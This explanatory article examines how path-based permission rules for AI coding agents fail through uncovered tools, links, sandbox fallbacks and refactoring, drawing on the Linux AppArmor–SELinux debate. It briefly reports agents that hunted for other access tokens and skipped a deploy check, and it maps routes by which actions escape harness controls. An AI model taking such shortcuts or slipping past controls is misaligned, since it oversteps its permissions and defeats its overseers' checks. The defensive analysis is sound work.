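# Path-based access rules for AI agents and what happens to them when code is restructured

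## What is a path-based access rule, and what is it asked to protect?

A path-based access rule, or path rule, allows, blocks or requires confirmation for an action on a file, based on the file's name and location. Programmers write these rules for coding agents, language models that change software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Typical rules forbid an agent from reading the file that contains the passwords or editing the folder that contains the login code. These rules are easy to write and check, and they give the same result every time.

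Path-based rules also rest on the assumption that the thing worth protecting will stay where it was when someone wrote the rule. But programmers and agents restructure code all the time. They move, rename, split and replace it, sometimes without changing what the program does and sometimes with a change that nobody intended. Whether a path rule still protects the program's security afterwards depends first on how an agent accesses files.

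### How a coding agent acts on files

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on code, it needs a program called a harness, which sends it prompts, carries out the actions its replies request and returns the results. A request for an action, such as editing a file or running a command, is a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At each step, the model produces either a tool call or a closing message to the user. After executing a tool call, the harness appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

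Users usually don't name the files they want an agent to work on. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example in which the user asks only for the authentication bug to be fixed. The agent then searches for relevant files, reads several, makes edits across them and runs the tests. So whoever writes the access rules must do so before anyone knows which files the job will touch.

Access rules apply after a model requests an action and before the action runs. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats the model as an untrusted component whose reply is "a request, not a decision". A permission layer in the harness decides whether a call may run. Below it there may be a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a process and the processes it starts. The sandbox limits what a command can reach while it is running. Path rules for agents belong mostly to the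 permission layer.

### A rule in use

A firm might run a small web application that shows customers their invoices. The application's login and permission code is in the folder `auth`. `auth/login.py` checks passwords and starts sessions, and `auth/permissions.py` contains the function that determines whether a user may open a particular invoice. The web pages are in `pages`, and `pages/invoices.py` calls that function before it shows anything. `settings.toml` sets how long a session lasts, `.env` holds the database password, and `requirements.txt` lists the outside packages, including the one that encodes customers' passwords for storage.

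The team wants an agent to work on the pages and leave the login code alone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the settings might read:

```json
"permissions": {
  "deny":  ["Edit(/auth/**)", "Read(.env)"],
  "ask":   ["Edit(/settings.toml)"],
  "allow": ["Edit(/pages/**)", "Edit(/auth/login.py)"]
}
```

Each entry names a kind of action and, in parentheses, a path pattern. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny list, then the ask list, then the allow list, and applies the first match. If the model requests an edit to `auth/login.py`, the deny pattern matches and the harness refuses. The allow entry for that file has no effect, because a more specific rule gets no priority over a broader one. An edit to `settings.toml` matches the ask list, so the harness prompts the user. An edit to `pages/invoices.py` proceeds without a prompt.

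The permission mode decides anything the rules don't cover, such as an edit to a new `shared/access.py` that is on none of the lists. Manual mode prompts the user. In auto mode, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which edits inside the project folder skip this review because the user can inspect them later through version control. Deny rules apply in every mode, so a path rule may be the only check that runs before an ordinary source file is edited.

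The patterns are globs, a wildcard notation that Claude Code borrows from `.gitignore`, the file in which programmers list what version control should skip. A single `*` stands for any text within one segment of a path, and `**` runs across folders. Small differences in spelling change the reach of a rule:

| Entry in the deny list | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| `Edit(/auth/**)` | everything under the top-level `auth` | `vendor/auth/login.py` |
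| `Edit(auth/**)` | everything under any folder named `auth`, at any depth | `authentication/login.py` |
| `Edit(/auth/*.py)` | `auth/login.py` | `auth/tokens/reset.py` |
| `Read(.env)` | a file named `.env` in any folder of the project | `.env.local` |

In an allow list, `auth/**` would match only the top-level folder. Claude Code reads that pattern broadly when it refuses and narrowly when it permits, which is the right way round for a safety control. Nothing in the procedure depends on what a file contains. (Which of an agent's actions the harness can match against a path at all is a separate problem.)

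The harness enforces these rules regardless of what the model decides. Teams also write prohibitions into instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the model reads as part of its prompt. Those instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the harness permits. Access rules and written instructions are easy to confuse because both may contain the words "do not", but they overlap little. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, searched 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files for security rules and found that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce roughly 4 to 16 percent of the rules the search caught, depending on how closely a control had to fit the wording. The search caught about two thirds of the security rules in the files that an annotator read in full. A deny entry can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control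 can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and paths and don't inspect commits for secrets.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a one-page rules file for agents to read with a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Agents attempted forbidden requests in five of the 90 steps run behind the filter, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked them all. Five is far too few to tell whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour, and because of a scripting error, no agent faced the mock service with the rules file but without the filter. The filter's result depends less on sample size, because the filter did not use a model and worked the same way whatever the agent had read.

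Enforced rules still seem to be rare in shared projects. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 10,008 public repositories with agent configuration. Under 1 percent of them declared permissions, though that count rests on only 31 confirmed cases. Individual users do write rules, often to avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

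### Location, meaning, capability

An alternative to a path rule is a semantic check, which evaluates a change or an action by what it does rather than by file location. The check can be a program analysis, a test or a model. For the invoice application, a test could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check that the request is refused. The result doesn't depend on which file holds the permission function. The reviewing model in auto mode is also a semantic check, since Anthropic instructs it to weigh the real effect of a command over its wording.

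Or one can limit what code can do in the first place. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it names. In a program, a capability is a reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it, so code that never received the reference can't use the resource. For example, the invoice page might receive an object that returns only the logged-in customer's invoices, and have no other access to the database. Most software instead relies on ambient authority, which means that any code in a process can open whatever files and connections the process may open, without having been given the right to do so.

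Sandboxes don't quite fit this scheme, because people usually configure them by location, but the operating system enforces the limits on running processes, whatever tool call started them. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, sorts the controls by what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. Codex has a separate setting for each. Claude Code's permission rules cover both at the level of the tool call, and the sandbox adds a further boundary beneath them.

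Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder give a standard for judging all of these. Least privilege means every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized.

Agents make both harder to achieve. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that an agent chooses among plans that need different permissions, so the smallest sufficient set isn't settled when the user hands over the task. They add that one action by an agent can have effects across tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call may not cover those effects. In the invoice team's case, if someone tells the agent to fix the authentication bug, the rule on `auth` probably forbids the edit that the job requires.

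### Four situations that put a rule to the test

How much a refusal helps depends on why the agent made the request. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and they apply to path rules with little change.

The agent may make an honest mistake about what an action affects, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. In the invoice application, it might "clean up" a function in `auth/permissions.py` that looks unused but is still in use. Path rules work best in cases like this because the task didn't need the edit, so the agent can continue elsewhere after the harness refuses it.

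The agent may also take a shortcut that the user wouldn't approve in order to finish the job. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent ran into an authentication error and began to search environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check. On the invoice team, an agent might face a failing page test that would pass if the permission function were loosened. A rule on `auth` blocks that edit, but the test still fails, and the agent still has a task to complete and many other files it may edit.

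A third possibility is prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page, a code comment, or a tool's output. The aim then comes from an outsider, who may know which folder names and rules are commonly used.

The last case is deliberate evasion, where a model pursues its own goal and treats the rule as an obstacle. When Anthropic described auto mode, it reported that it had not seen this in practice and that it evaluates every model for it before release. It tuned the reviewing model to catch mistakes and shortcuts because its internal testing had produced specific examples of those.

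Anthropic concludes that the same defence, blocking the action, applies in all four cases. That works for a check that recognises a harmful action wherever it occurs. It works less well for a path rule, which blocks only actions on the paths it names, so the protection depends a good deal on whether the agent stops when refused or tries to reach the same end through another file. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that some systems of their day had features that caught accidents but could not stop a determined user, and that "it would be a mistake to claim that such systems provide any security". That seems right as a definition of security, but it is a weak reason to do without path rules, because much of the trouble Anthropic has recorded came from agents that were trying to help.

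### Secrecy, content and behaviour

Saltzer and Schroeder also separate the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification, and path rules follow the same division. A rule against reading is meant to keep a file secret, and a rule against editing is meant to keep its content unchanged. A settings file printed in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study that used coding agents, contains both sorts. It lets the agent run nearly any command that stays off the web and edit nearly any file. But it denies reading of the folders where people keep login keys and cloud credentials, and editing of `~/.bashrc` and `~/.zshrc`, which the command line runs each time it starts. Unlike the keys, the startup files can be public, as long as nobody adds a line to them without permission.

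Content is the easiest of these for a path rule to protect, since the text of `auth/permissions.py` stays the same as long as nothing writes to that path. Secrecy is harder to protect because the database password in `.env` may also appear in a log or an old test file, which a rule on `.env` doesn't cover.

The invoice team wants to ensure that no customer can open another customer's invoice. This is a behaviour of the program, and a deny list can't express it. So they deny `Edit(/auth/**)` as a proxy, because the function that checks this permission is currently in that directory. But the behaviour can change without any edit to `auth`, since it also depends on the page that calls the function and on the rest of the behaviour's dependency closure, meaning all the files, settings and packages whose content can affect it. And if a colleague moves the function into `shared/access.py`, the harness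 will still refuse edits to `auth` but will let the agent rewrite the function.

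## When does a path rule miss the file it names?

A path rule can fail even when no file has moved. The agent may reach the file through an action that the harness never checks against the rule, or it may reach the file under another name. Coding agents have made the first problem an everyday one. Linux developers were already arguing about the second from 2006 to 2008, when they had to decide whether the kernel, the core of the operating system, should accept path-based access rules.

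### Which actions the rules reach

In Claude Code, an `Edit` rule applies to all the built-in tools that edit files. A `Read` deny rule applies to the built-in tools that read or search files, to files the user attaches by name, and to text that a connected editor shares. Anthropic describes part of this `Read` coverage as best effort. The harness also recognises common shell file commands, such as `cat` and `sed`, and checks the files they name. In the invoice application, a rule against reading `.env` therefore stops both the Read tool and `cat .env`.

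A path rule doesn't stop a program that opens the file itself. Suppose the agent finishes its work on the pages and runs a formatter, a tool that tidies the layout of source code, over the whole project. The tool call contains the formatter's name and a dot, which stands for the current folder. The harness finds no path under `auth` in that text, so it doesn't apply the rule against editing `auth`. The formatter runs as a separate process and rewrites every Python file in the project, including `auth/login.py`. It opens the files through the operating system without involving the harness, so the protected file is changed even though nobody tried to get around the rule.

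A rule can also have no effect because it names the wrong tool. Claude Code checks file access only against `Read` and `Edit` rules. It accepts an entry such as `Write(/auth/**)` in the deny list but never matches an edit against it, so the rule appears in a team's settings without protecting the files.

Path rules in other products cover different operations. Deep Agents, LangChain's framework for building agents, applies path rules only to its own file tools. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex in which the operating system enforces path rules on commands. Several of these controls don't cover MCP servers, which are outside programs that give an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol standard.

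| Control | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission rules | built-in file tools, recognised file commands, redirected input and output | scripts and other programs that open files themselves |
| Claude Code sandbox | shell commands and every process they start | built-in file tools, control of the screen |
| Deep Agents permissions | seven built-in file tools | custom tools, MCP tools, shell commands |
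| Codex permission profiles | local commands and every process they start | app connectors, MCP servers, browser control, exceptions the user approves |

Deep Agents handles the limits of its path rules rather well. A developer can let an agent run any command in an isolated environment, where the framework can't enforce path rules. If the developer writes a rule for files there, the framework raises an error. Before deleting a folder, it also checks every path inside and refuses the whole deletion if a rule protects any of them. Otherwise, an agent could delete a protected file by deleting its folder. However, Deep Agents allows any action that no rule matches, so a folder the developer forgets to cover is unprotected.

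### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox can restrict the formatter too, because every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, no matter what started it. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code adds the paths from `Read` and `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox's limits, so with the sandbox on, the formatter's write to `auth/login.py` fails. Codex's sandbox also covers such programs, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples.

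A sandbox that blocks `.env` also breaks the invoice application's tests if they load the database password from that file, because the kernel receives a request to open the file with no information about its purpose. The team then has to give the tests their own password or make an exception.

Users also have to switch on Claude Code's sandbox, and even then commands can run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation. Users can set it to refuse instead. Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox after an ordinary permission check, unless the team disables that option. Codex is stricter and refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the policy.

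Moving path rules into the operating system brings in a problem with timing. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to turn a pattern such as `**/*.env` into a list of actual files before the sandbox starts, and it searches only as deep as the user's settings tell it to. The rule misses a matching file below that depth. It would presumably also miss one that appears after the search, since the list describes the project as it stood at that moment. (And no sandbox of this kind helps with a file that a command writes now and a trusted program runs later.)

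Some teams write rules about commands instead of files. Anthropic warns that a command rule covers the way the agent usually writes the command and is not a security boundary around the program. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and found that 69.0 to 98.6 percent did not fully block the operations they targeted.

### Fifteen routes from a decision to its effect

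Product documentation describes one product at a time, but Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to map the general case in *guardscope*. They list 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, including built-in tools, new processes, network connections, calls to tool servers, and other agents. They consider each route under eight arrangements: a bare harness with no control, for comparison; three that use a gateway, which is a checkpoint on the traffic between the harness and its tool servers; three with a control inside the harness; and one with a control in the kernel. For each of the 120 combinations, Toyoda and colleagues worked out from the design whether the action would pass the control.

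Five routes get past every placement above the kernel:

- A tool inside the harness opens a file or a connection directly.
- The agent's code contacts a helper program or database on the same machine, which acts for it.
- The harness hands a job to a scheduler or background service, which runs it later.
- A process keeps working after the tool call that started it has returned.
- A tool server sends a request of its own back into the harness.

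None of the placements above the kernel covers these routes, so combining them doesn't help. Adding a gateway to a permission check gives the team more information about calls it was already checking. The harness placements in this analysis are permission checks without a sandbox, so the result is a reason to use a sandbox but is little evidence of how well one works.

Most of the map is reasoning from designs. The test workload's 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes. Five routes escape every control above the kernel, and the workload used only one of these, direct operations by the harness. A script replayed the same actions each time, with no model involved. On the four routes tested, the results matched the predictions. With both a gateway and a permission check in place, all seven calls to tool servers went through a check, while the other eight actions, including file writes and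 access to credentials, took effect without one.

One of Toyoda and colleagues' examples seems to be wrong about Claude Code. They cite its Read, Write and Edit tools as direct operations that a check in the harness can't inspect, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does compare those tool calls with its path rules. Other harnesses may well be unable to inspect such operations, and the tests ran on two of them, Pi and OpenClaw.

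ActPlane, the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, nearly reversed the results of the run with a gateway and a permission check. It checked seven of the eight actions that had escaped in that run, but missed one network message and all seven calls to tool servers. A kernel control could in theory cover 13 of the 15 routes, but it actually covers only events for which its developers have installed a hook, a point where the kernel pauses to consult it. Its records also contain less, because it receives the path of a file and the process requesting it, but not the tool call or task behind the request. Toyoda and colleagues recommend using controls at both levels, which fits what the product documentation implies. Without enforcement by the operating system, a rule on `auth` restricts only certain tool calls and leaves the folder open to any other program the agent can start.

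### One file, several names

An action that goes through a check may still name the file in a way the rule doesn't anticipate. On Linux and macOS, a file's content belongs to an internal record called an inode, and a path is a way to find it. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, and a program that opens the link normally gets the file at that other path. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same inode, equivalent to the first.

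When a request goes through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both the path in the request and the path the link leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. In Anthropic's example, the agent may read a project folder but not a folder of login keys, and a link in the project leads to one of the keys. The allow rule doesn't apply because the key is outside the project, and the deny rule does because the key is in the forbidden folder. If an allow rule needed only one match, a link inside the project would open whatever it pointed to, and if a deny rule needed both, any link from outside the forbidden folder would bypass it.

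The Edit and Write tools are stricter still. If the path in a request is itself a link, they reject the request and direct the model to the link's target, so the model has to name the real file in its next request.

Links also cause trouble for the people who write the rules. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `/etc` didn't cover files that the agent requested under `/private/etc` until version 2.1.268. A similar case arises in Git, the version control system, where a project's `.git` can be a folder or a one-line file that points to a folder elsewhere. When it is a file, Codex protects both the file and the folder it points to, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

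A path can also start leading to a different file after the harness checks it but before a tool opens it. Suppose a build tool keeps a link named `current` pointed at the latest release. The harness checks `current` and approves it, the build tool moves the link to a new release, and the agent's tool opens a file that the harness never checked. Claude Code therefore confirms, when a tool opens an approved file, that the path still leads to the approved location. If it can't work out where a path leads, for instance because two links point at each other, the file tools refuse the request.

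The same path can also refer to different folders depending on which settings it appears in. In Claude Code's permission rules for a project, `/auth` means the `auth` folder at the top of the project. In its sandbox settings, `/auth` means a folder at the top of the disk. If the invoice team copied the path from the permission rules into the sandbox settings, the sandbox would protect a folder that probably doesn't exist. In a user's personal settings, a rule on `/secrets/**` protects a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own settings folder.

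Following symbolic links deals with much of this, but it doesn't help with hard links, because each one is an ordinary path that doesn't point to the others. A rule that works by name has to cover every name the file could have, or someone has to control who can create new ones. Much of the Linux dispute was about whether that disqualifies path rules altogether.

### AppArmor and SELinux

Linux has a common interface for adding security modules to the kernel. In early 2006, SELinux was the only module in the official kernel that used it. SELinux labels each file, and its rules grant programs access to files with particular labels. AppArmor, a module that the software company Novell wanted to add, has a list of permitted paths for each program it confines. The program can't access any file that isn't on its list.

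*The AppArmor debate begins*, an April 2006 article on the Linux news site LWN, states the main objection to path-based control as "a given file name is not the file itself". In its example, AppArmor blocks a program from `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps users' encrypted passwords. If an attacker gives that file a second name in a place the program may use, the program can read the passwords there. Under SELinux, the file has the same label whichever name a program uses. Stephen Smalley, an SELinux developer, called path-based control "technically unsound". At that summer's meeting of kernel developers, he showed a slide declaring the mechanism harmful and argued that anything based on path names is nondeterministic (LWN, *Kernel Summit 2006*).

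AppArmor's supporters proposed a practical solution, controlling who can create links to a protected file, and AppArmor tried to do this. Crispin Cowan, its architect, gave a more general answer in the comments under LWN's report. Extra names are a problem for a list of forbidden files, he wrote, but AppArmor lists permitted files. If a program may read `/etc/shadow`, another name for the file makes no difference. If it may not, a new name helps only if it falls within a permitted path, and whoever created it there must already have had considerable privileges. He added that labels have the opposite ambiguity. One label can cover many files, so a rule can't allow access to just one of them unless someone relabels the rest.

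Cowan's answer is a good one for a mail server that needs a few dozen files, but it is much weaker for a coding agent. The invoice team's rule on `auth` forbids one folder in a largely open project, and Cowan conceded that this kind of list is vulnerable to extra names. A coding agent is also more like a text editor than a mail server. A reader had raised the text editor's case under the April article: it has to open files all over the system, so its list of permitted paths is long, and a second name could turn up for any of them.

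Another reader used the `/etc/shadow` example to argue the opposite. If someone puts a new file at that path, SELinux keeps protecting the old file while every program that checks passwords opens the new one. The reply was that programs can check the label before they trust the file, and that ordinary users can add a name to a file much more easily than they can replace what `/etc/shadow` refers to. Both points are fair, but the example shows that for some files, the thing worth protecting is whatever file is at the path, which the original objection didn't address.

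The *AppArmor FAQ* (2007), which AppArmor's developers posted to the kernel developers' mailing list, mainly argues that paths suit integrity because programs find their files by name and depend on getting the right ones. For example, the login program relies on `/etc/passwd` leading to a valid list of accounts. Labels suit secrecy, according to the FAQ, because a label stays with data as the data moves through the system. The FAQ concedes that either approach can protect both secrecy and integrity, and claims only that each makes one of them easier.

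The integrity argument fits source code well. The invoice page loads its permission function from `auth/permissions.py`, and Python runs whatever file it finds there. As long as the page and the rule use the same path, the rule guards the code that runs. A colleague who moves the function has to update the path in the page, or the application will stop working. Updating the rule is easy to forget because nothing stops working if it keeps the old path.

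### What happens when someone renames a file

Andreas Gruenbacher, who worked on AppArmor, wrote in a message to Smalley that the two models diverge "as soon as files are renamed" (Gruenbacher, 2007). In SELinux the label stays with the file, while in AppArmor it stays with the name. If a colleague renames `auth/permissions.py` to `shared/access.py`, a label would still mark the file as login code, but the rule on `auth` would no longer cover it. If somebody then creates a new `auth/permissions.py`, the path rule covers it at once. A label system first has to label the new file, and the result depends on how it chooses the label.

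Gruenbacher's best point was his reply to Smalley, who had objected that SELinux's kernel code never uses a path to make a decision. Gruenbacher agreed, but said that a trusted program had originally assigned the labels by path. Leaving aside new and relabelled files, SELinux therefore decides according to the paths that files had when they were labelled. Someone still has to judge that everything in `auth` is sensitive, but with labels they do so when the files are labelled.

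Smalley also objected that AppArmor gives no overall view of who can use a given file, because that information is spread across the rules for every program and depends on the name each program uses. Gruenbacher granted that AppArmor's rules don't show directly which files the system treats alike, but he held that they still amount to a policy. Smalley's last objection was that names are "far less tranquil than labels", meaning they change more often. Gruenbacher replied that a perfectly stable system would have to forbid relabelling in a label-based model and renaming in a path-based one, and that neither ban is realistic. That comparison seems too even-handed for source code, because programmers routinely rename files and few of them ever change a security label.

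Both sides knew of SEEdit, a project that tried to combine the models by translating path rules like AppArmor's into SELinux labels. According to the AppArmor FAQ, every policy change then meant relabelling the whole file system, and the rules couldn't apply to files that didn't exist yet. Gruenbacher called the result a static snapshot, but thought the problem with new files was probably fixable. He concluded that neither model can express the other. Nearly twenty years later, Codex has much the same weakness as SEEdit because it searches in advance for files that match a pattern.

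### How the dispute ended

David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reviewed the arguments against AppArmor in June 2007 and found little merit in the claim that labels are simply more secure (Wagner, 2007). Path-based control has strengths and weaknesses, he wrote, and users and Linux distributions could weigh them better than the kernel's developers could. He did accept one objection, that AppArmor controlled access to files but not to the network or to communication between processes, so an attacker who took over a confined program might escape through those channels. Sandboxes had long been expected to provide complete mediation, which AppArmor did not. Wagner still thought that controlling files was the hard part and that AppArmor was about two thirds of the way to a tool that could support strong security claims.

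The criticism that persuaded a sympathetic outsider was about coverage, and it applies even more strongly to agents. AppArmor checked file access in the kernel for every program it confined, but a rule in an agent's harness may miss file accesses by any program the agent starts.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the kernel, wanted to end the argument more than he wanted to decide which side was right. At the 2006 meeting he had sided with the developers who didn't think AppArmor's use of path names should keep it out. In October 2007 he wrote that his biggest reason for accepting AppArmor and another module, SMACK, would be "to inject a sense of reality in people" who treated SELinux as the only answer (Torvalds, 2007). By April 2008 he had ruled that path-based modules were acceptable in the kernel, as Corbet (2008) reported in *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security*. Some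 developers remained sceptical, but that alone could no longer keep such a module out. Corbet wrote that path-based approaches seemed "secure enough" for a number of uses. The ruling let the two approaches coexist but did not establish that paths are as safe as labels.

In March 2010 the kernel developer Alan Cox wrote that path names are references that keep changing and that the object is what matters. Cox (2010) asked readers to imagine the Unix command for changing a file's permissions applying to the path instead of the file. Torvalds (2010) answered that this was only partly true, because what makes `/etc/passwd` special is its path. In the same discussion, someone defended SELinux by noting that a picture copied into a user's `public_html`, the folder for a personal website, automatically gets a label that lets the web server read it. Torvalds replied that he had been saying all along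 that labels can imitate decisions based on paths, though not always in the most direct way. He also said "We'll merge it" about AppArmor, which Ubuntu was already using.

### Landlock

A later Linux module, Landlock, combines features of both approaches. With AppArmor and SELinux, an administrator sets the policy. According to *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026), any process can use Landlock to restrict itself, even without special privileges, and a Landlock rule can only add to the restrictions already in force. This suits a harness, which usually runs as an ordinary user's program. OpenAI lists Landlock among the fallbacks that Codex's sandbox can use on Linux.

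To make a Landlock rule, a program opens a folder and passes the kernel a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open folder. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a program opens `/usr` and allows itself to read everything beneath it. Its attempts to write then fail unless it adds another rule. The path is used only to open the folder. After that, the rule is attached to the folder itself, so it still applies if someone renames the folder or reaches it through a link. Landlock rules also list what is permitted, as AppArmor's do, so Cowan's answer about extra names applies here too. But a rule covers only what is currently beneath the folder, so it stops covering a file that another program moves elsewhere.

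### What a label can follow

For the invoice team, a label would keep `auth/permissions.py` closed to the agent after a colleague renamed it, at least on the machine where that happened. But Git records each file's content and path, not its SELinux label. When the colleague's change reaches another machine, Git deletes the old file there and creates a new one, which gets its label from the folder it lands in, much as the picture in `public_html` did. An agent on that machine would find the permission function in a file with the same label as everything else in `shared`.

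Restructuring also often moves less than a whole file. For example, someone might copy the permission function from `auth/permissions.py` into an existing `shared/access.py` without renaming or creating a file. The original function keeps its label, but the copy has the label of `shared/access.py`.

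## Why does protecting a file not protect the behaviour it implements?

Suppose every path rule works perfectly, so the agent can't change anything in `auth`. The invoice team still couldn't be sure that customers see only their own invoices, because that behaviour also depends on files outside the folder.

### The condition a write rule has to meet

Let b be a behaviour of the program, such as "no customer can open another customer's invoice". Its dependency closure, D(b), contains every file, setting and package whose content can change b. To find it, start with the code that runs when a customer asks for an invoice. Add everything that code imports or reads, and everything that goes into building it. Then do the same for each addition until nothing new turns up. Let P be the set of files that the agent can't change. A rule against editing fixes b only if

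D(b) ⊆ P

or in words, only if every member of the closure is protected. If some member is outside P, then an edit to it can change b, and the rule allows that edit. If all of them are in P, the agent can edit only files that b doesn't depend on.

The closure must include some places where no file exists yet. Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text files, loads every configuration file in a folder, so adding a file there can change the result without editing any existing file. In such cases the whole folder belongs in D(b).

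It is safer to include too much in the closure than too little. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a similar closure for skills, which are folders of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. It notes that leaving something out threatens the guarantee, while including too much only leads to extra refusals and requests for approval.

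The condition also has to stay true after every change to the program. Once it holds, the agent can't break it alone, because a file joins the closure only when something already in the closure starts to refer to it, and the agent can't edit anything in the closure. But a colleague who is allowed to edit `auth` can break the condition without noticing, and so can an agent given permission to edit it for one job.

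In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) took a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment script, from each of 20 public repositories and traced which other files in the repository determine what the approved run does. The resulting sets of files ranged in size from 2 to 44, with a median of five. Of the 542 commits that changed a file in a set, 296 left the approved file unchanged. Hossen searched for projects that spread decisions over several files, so these figures don't describe the average project.

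### Twelve files behind one invoice

For the invoice application, the closure might look like this. The files and all the numbers that follow from them are invented.

| File | What it contributes | If the agent requests an edit |
|---|---|---|
| `auth/login.py` | establishes which customer is asking | refused |
| `auth/permissions.py` | decides whether that customer may open the invoice | refused |
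| `auth/__init__.py` | runs whenever other code imports from `auth` | refused |
| `settings.toml` | sets how long a login lasts on a shared computer | user decides |
| `pages/invoices.py` | calls the permission function, then shows the invoice | allowed |
| `shared/roles.py` | works out whether the user is a customer or an employee | no rule |
| `shared/database.py` | fetches the invoice and the name of its owner | no rule |
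| `app.py` | connects web addresses to pages | no rule |
| `requirements.txt` | lists the outside packages | no rule |
| `requirements.lock` | fixes the exact version of each package | no rule |
| `build.sh` | assembles the files of a release | no rule |
| `Dockerfile` | sets up the environment the release runs in | no rule |

The rule on `auth` covers three of the 12 files that decide the outcome. In auto mode, the reviewing model doesn't check edits inside the project folder, so the agent could change eight of the other nine files before anyone looked at the edits.

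A quarter of the files are protected, but the files don't all carry the same risk. Most edits to the `Dockerfile` have nothing to do with invoices, and a few lines of `auth/permissions.py` matter more than all of `build.sh`. The lock file also counts as one file, and the protected share would be far smaller if each package it pins were counted separately.

The riskiest gap is probably `pages/invoices.py`, because the agent has to work there. While tidying the page, the agent could remove the call to the permission function. The function would still be correct, but nothing would use it. A path rule can't block that edit while allowing the page edits the team wants. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, similarly reports that policies on which files an agent could create, change or delete couldn't prevent every unintended edit inside a file the agent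 was allowed to change.

### Four ordinary refactorings

Refactoring means restructuring code without intending to change what it does. Suppose a colleague who is allowed to edit `auth` refactors the login code four times over a few months, and all the tests pass each time.

- **Extracting a helper.** Two pages need to know who owns a document, so the colleague moves that comparison out of `auth/permissions.py` into a new `shared/ownership.py`. The closure grows to 13 files, still with three protected.
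- **Renaming a module.** The permission code now covers more than logins, so `auth/permissions.py` becomes `access/permissions.py`. The closure is still 13 files, but only two of them are protected.
- **Adopting a library.** A well-maintained package replaces the team's own password and session code, and `auth/login.py` shrinks to a few lines that call it. The count doesn't change, because the lock file was already in the closure. But the code that establishes who is asking now depends on a version number in that file, which the agent edits whenever it adds a package.
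- **Moving a constant into settings.** The list of staff roles that may open any invoice moves from the permission code into `settings.toml`, so that the support team can change it more easily. Again the count stays the same while part of the decision moves.

The rule on `auth` now protects two files that no longer determine who may open an invoice. The file count reflects only half of the changes, because the last two moved decision logic between files that were already in the closure.

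Using a copy of a public repository, Hossen showed that editing a settings file can alter what a policy program does without changing a byte of the program itself. The program decides how many people must approve a change, and it reads its thresholds from a separate file. Editing one line of that file lowered the number of approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

Agents also refactor code. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) covers 14,998 commits by coding agents in Java projects, about nine in ten of them by Codex. A detection tool found at least one refactoring in 5,789 of the commits, or 39 percent. More than a third of the individual refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring, which suggests that agents often rename things and extract small helpers while fixing bugs or adding features.

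Most of these changes wouldn't affect a path rule, though. The most common type was renaming a variable, which leaves every file where it was. Moving a class, which in Java usually means moving a file, appeared in 136 of the 3,907 commits that announced a refactoring, or about 3.5 percent. A move is rare in any one commit, but a path rule may stay in place for years, and a move becomes more likely over that time.

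### Protecting the whole closure

The obvious repair is to add the other nine files to the deny list. Hossen calls an approval sound if it covers every file the run is configured to read, and exact if it covers those files and no others. For a path rule, sound means D(b) ⊆ P, and exact means D(b) = P. An exact rule therefore gives the guarantee while blocking the fewest files.

A rule on the whole closure still interferes with much of the agent's work. Suppose the team gives the agent 40 tasks a month. Eight change the invoice page, four add or upgrade a package, two add a setting, two change a database query, and two concern the login code. The other 22 involve only other pages, tests and documentation. The original rule on `auth` interferes with two tasks, while a rule on the whole closure interferes with 18, or 45 percent. Those 18 include all the work on the invoice page, which is part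 of what the team wanted the agent for.

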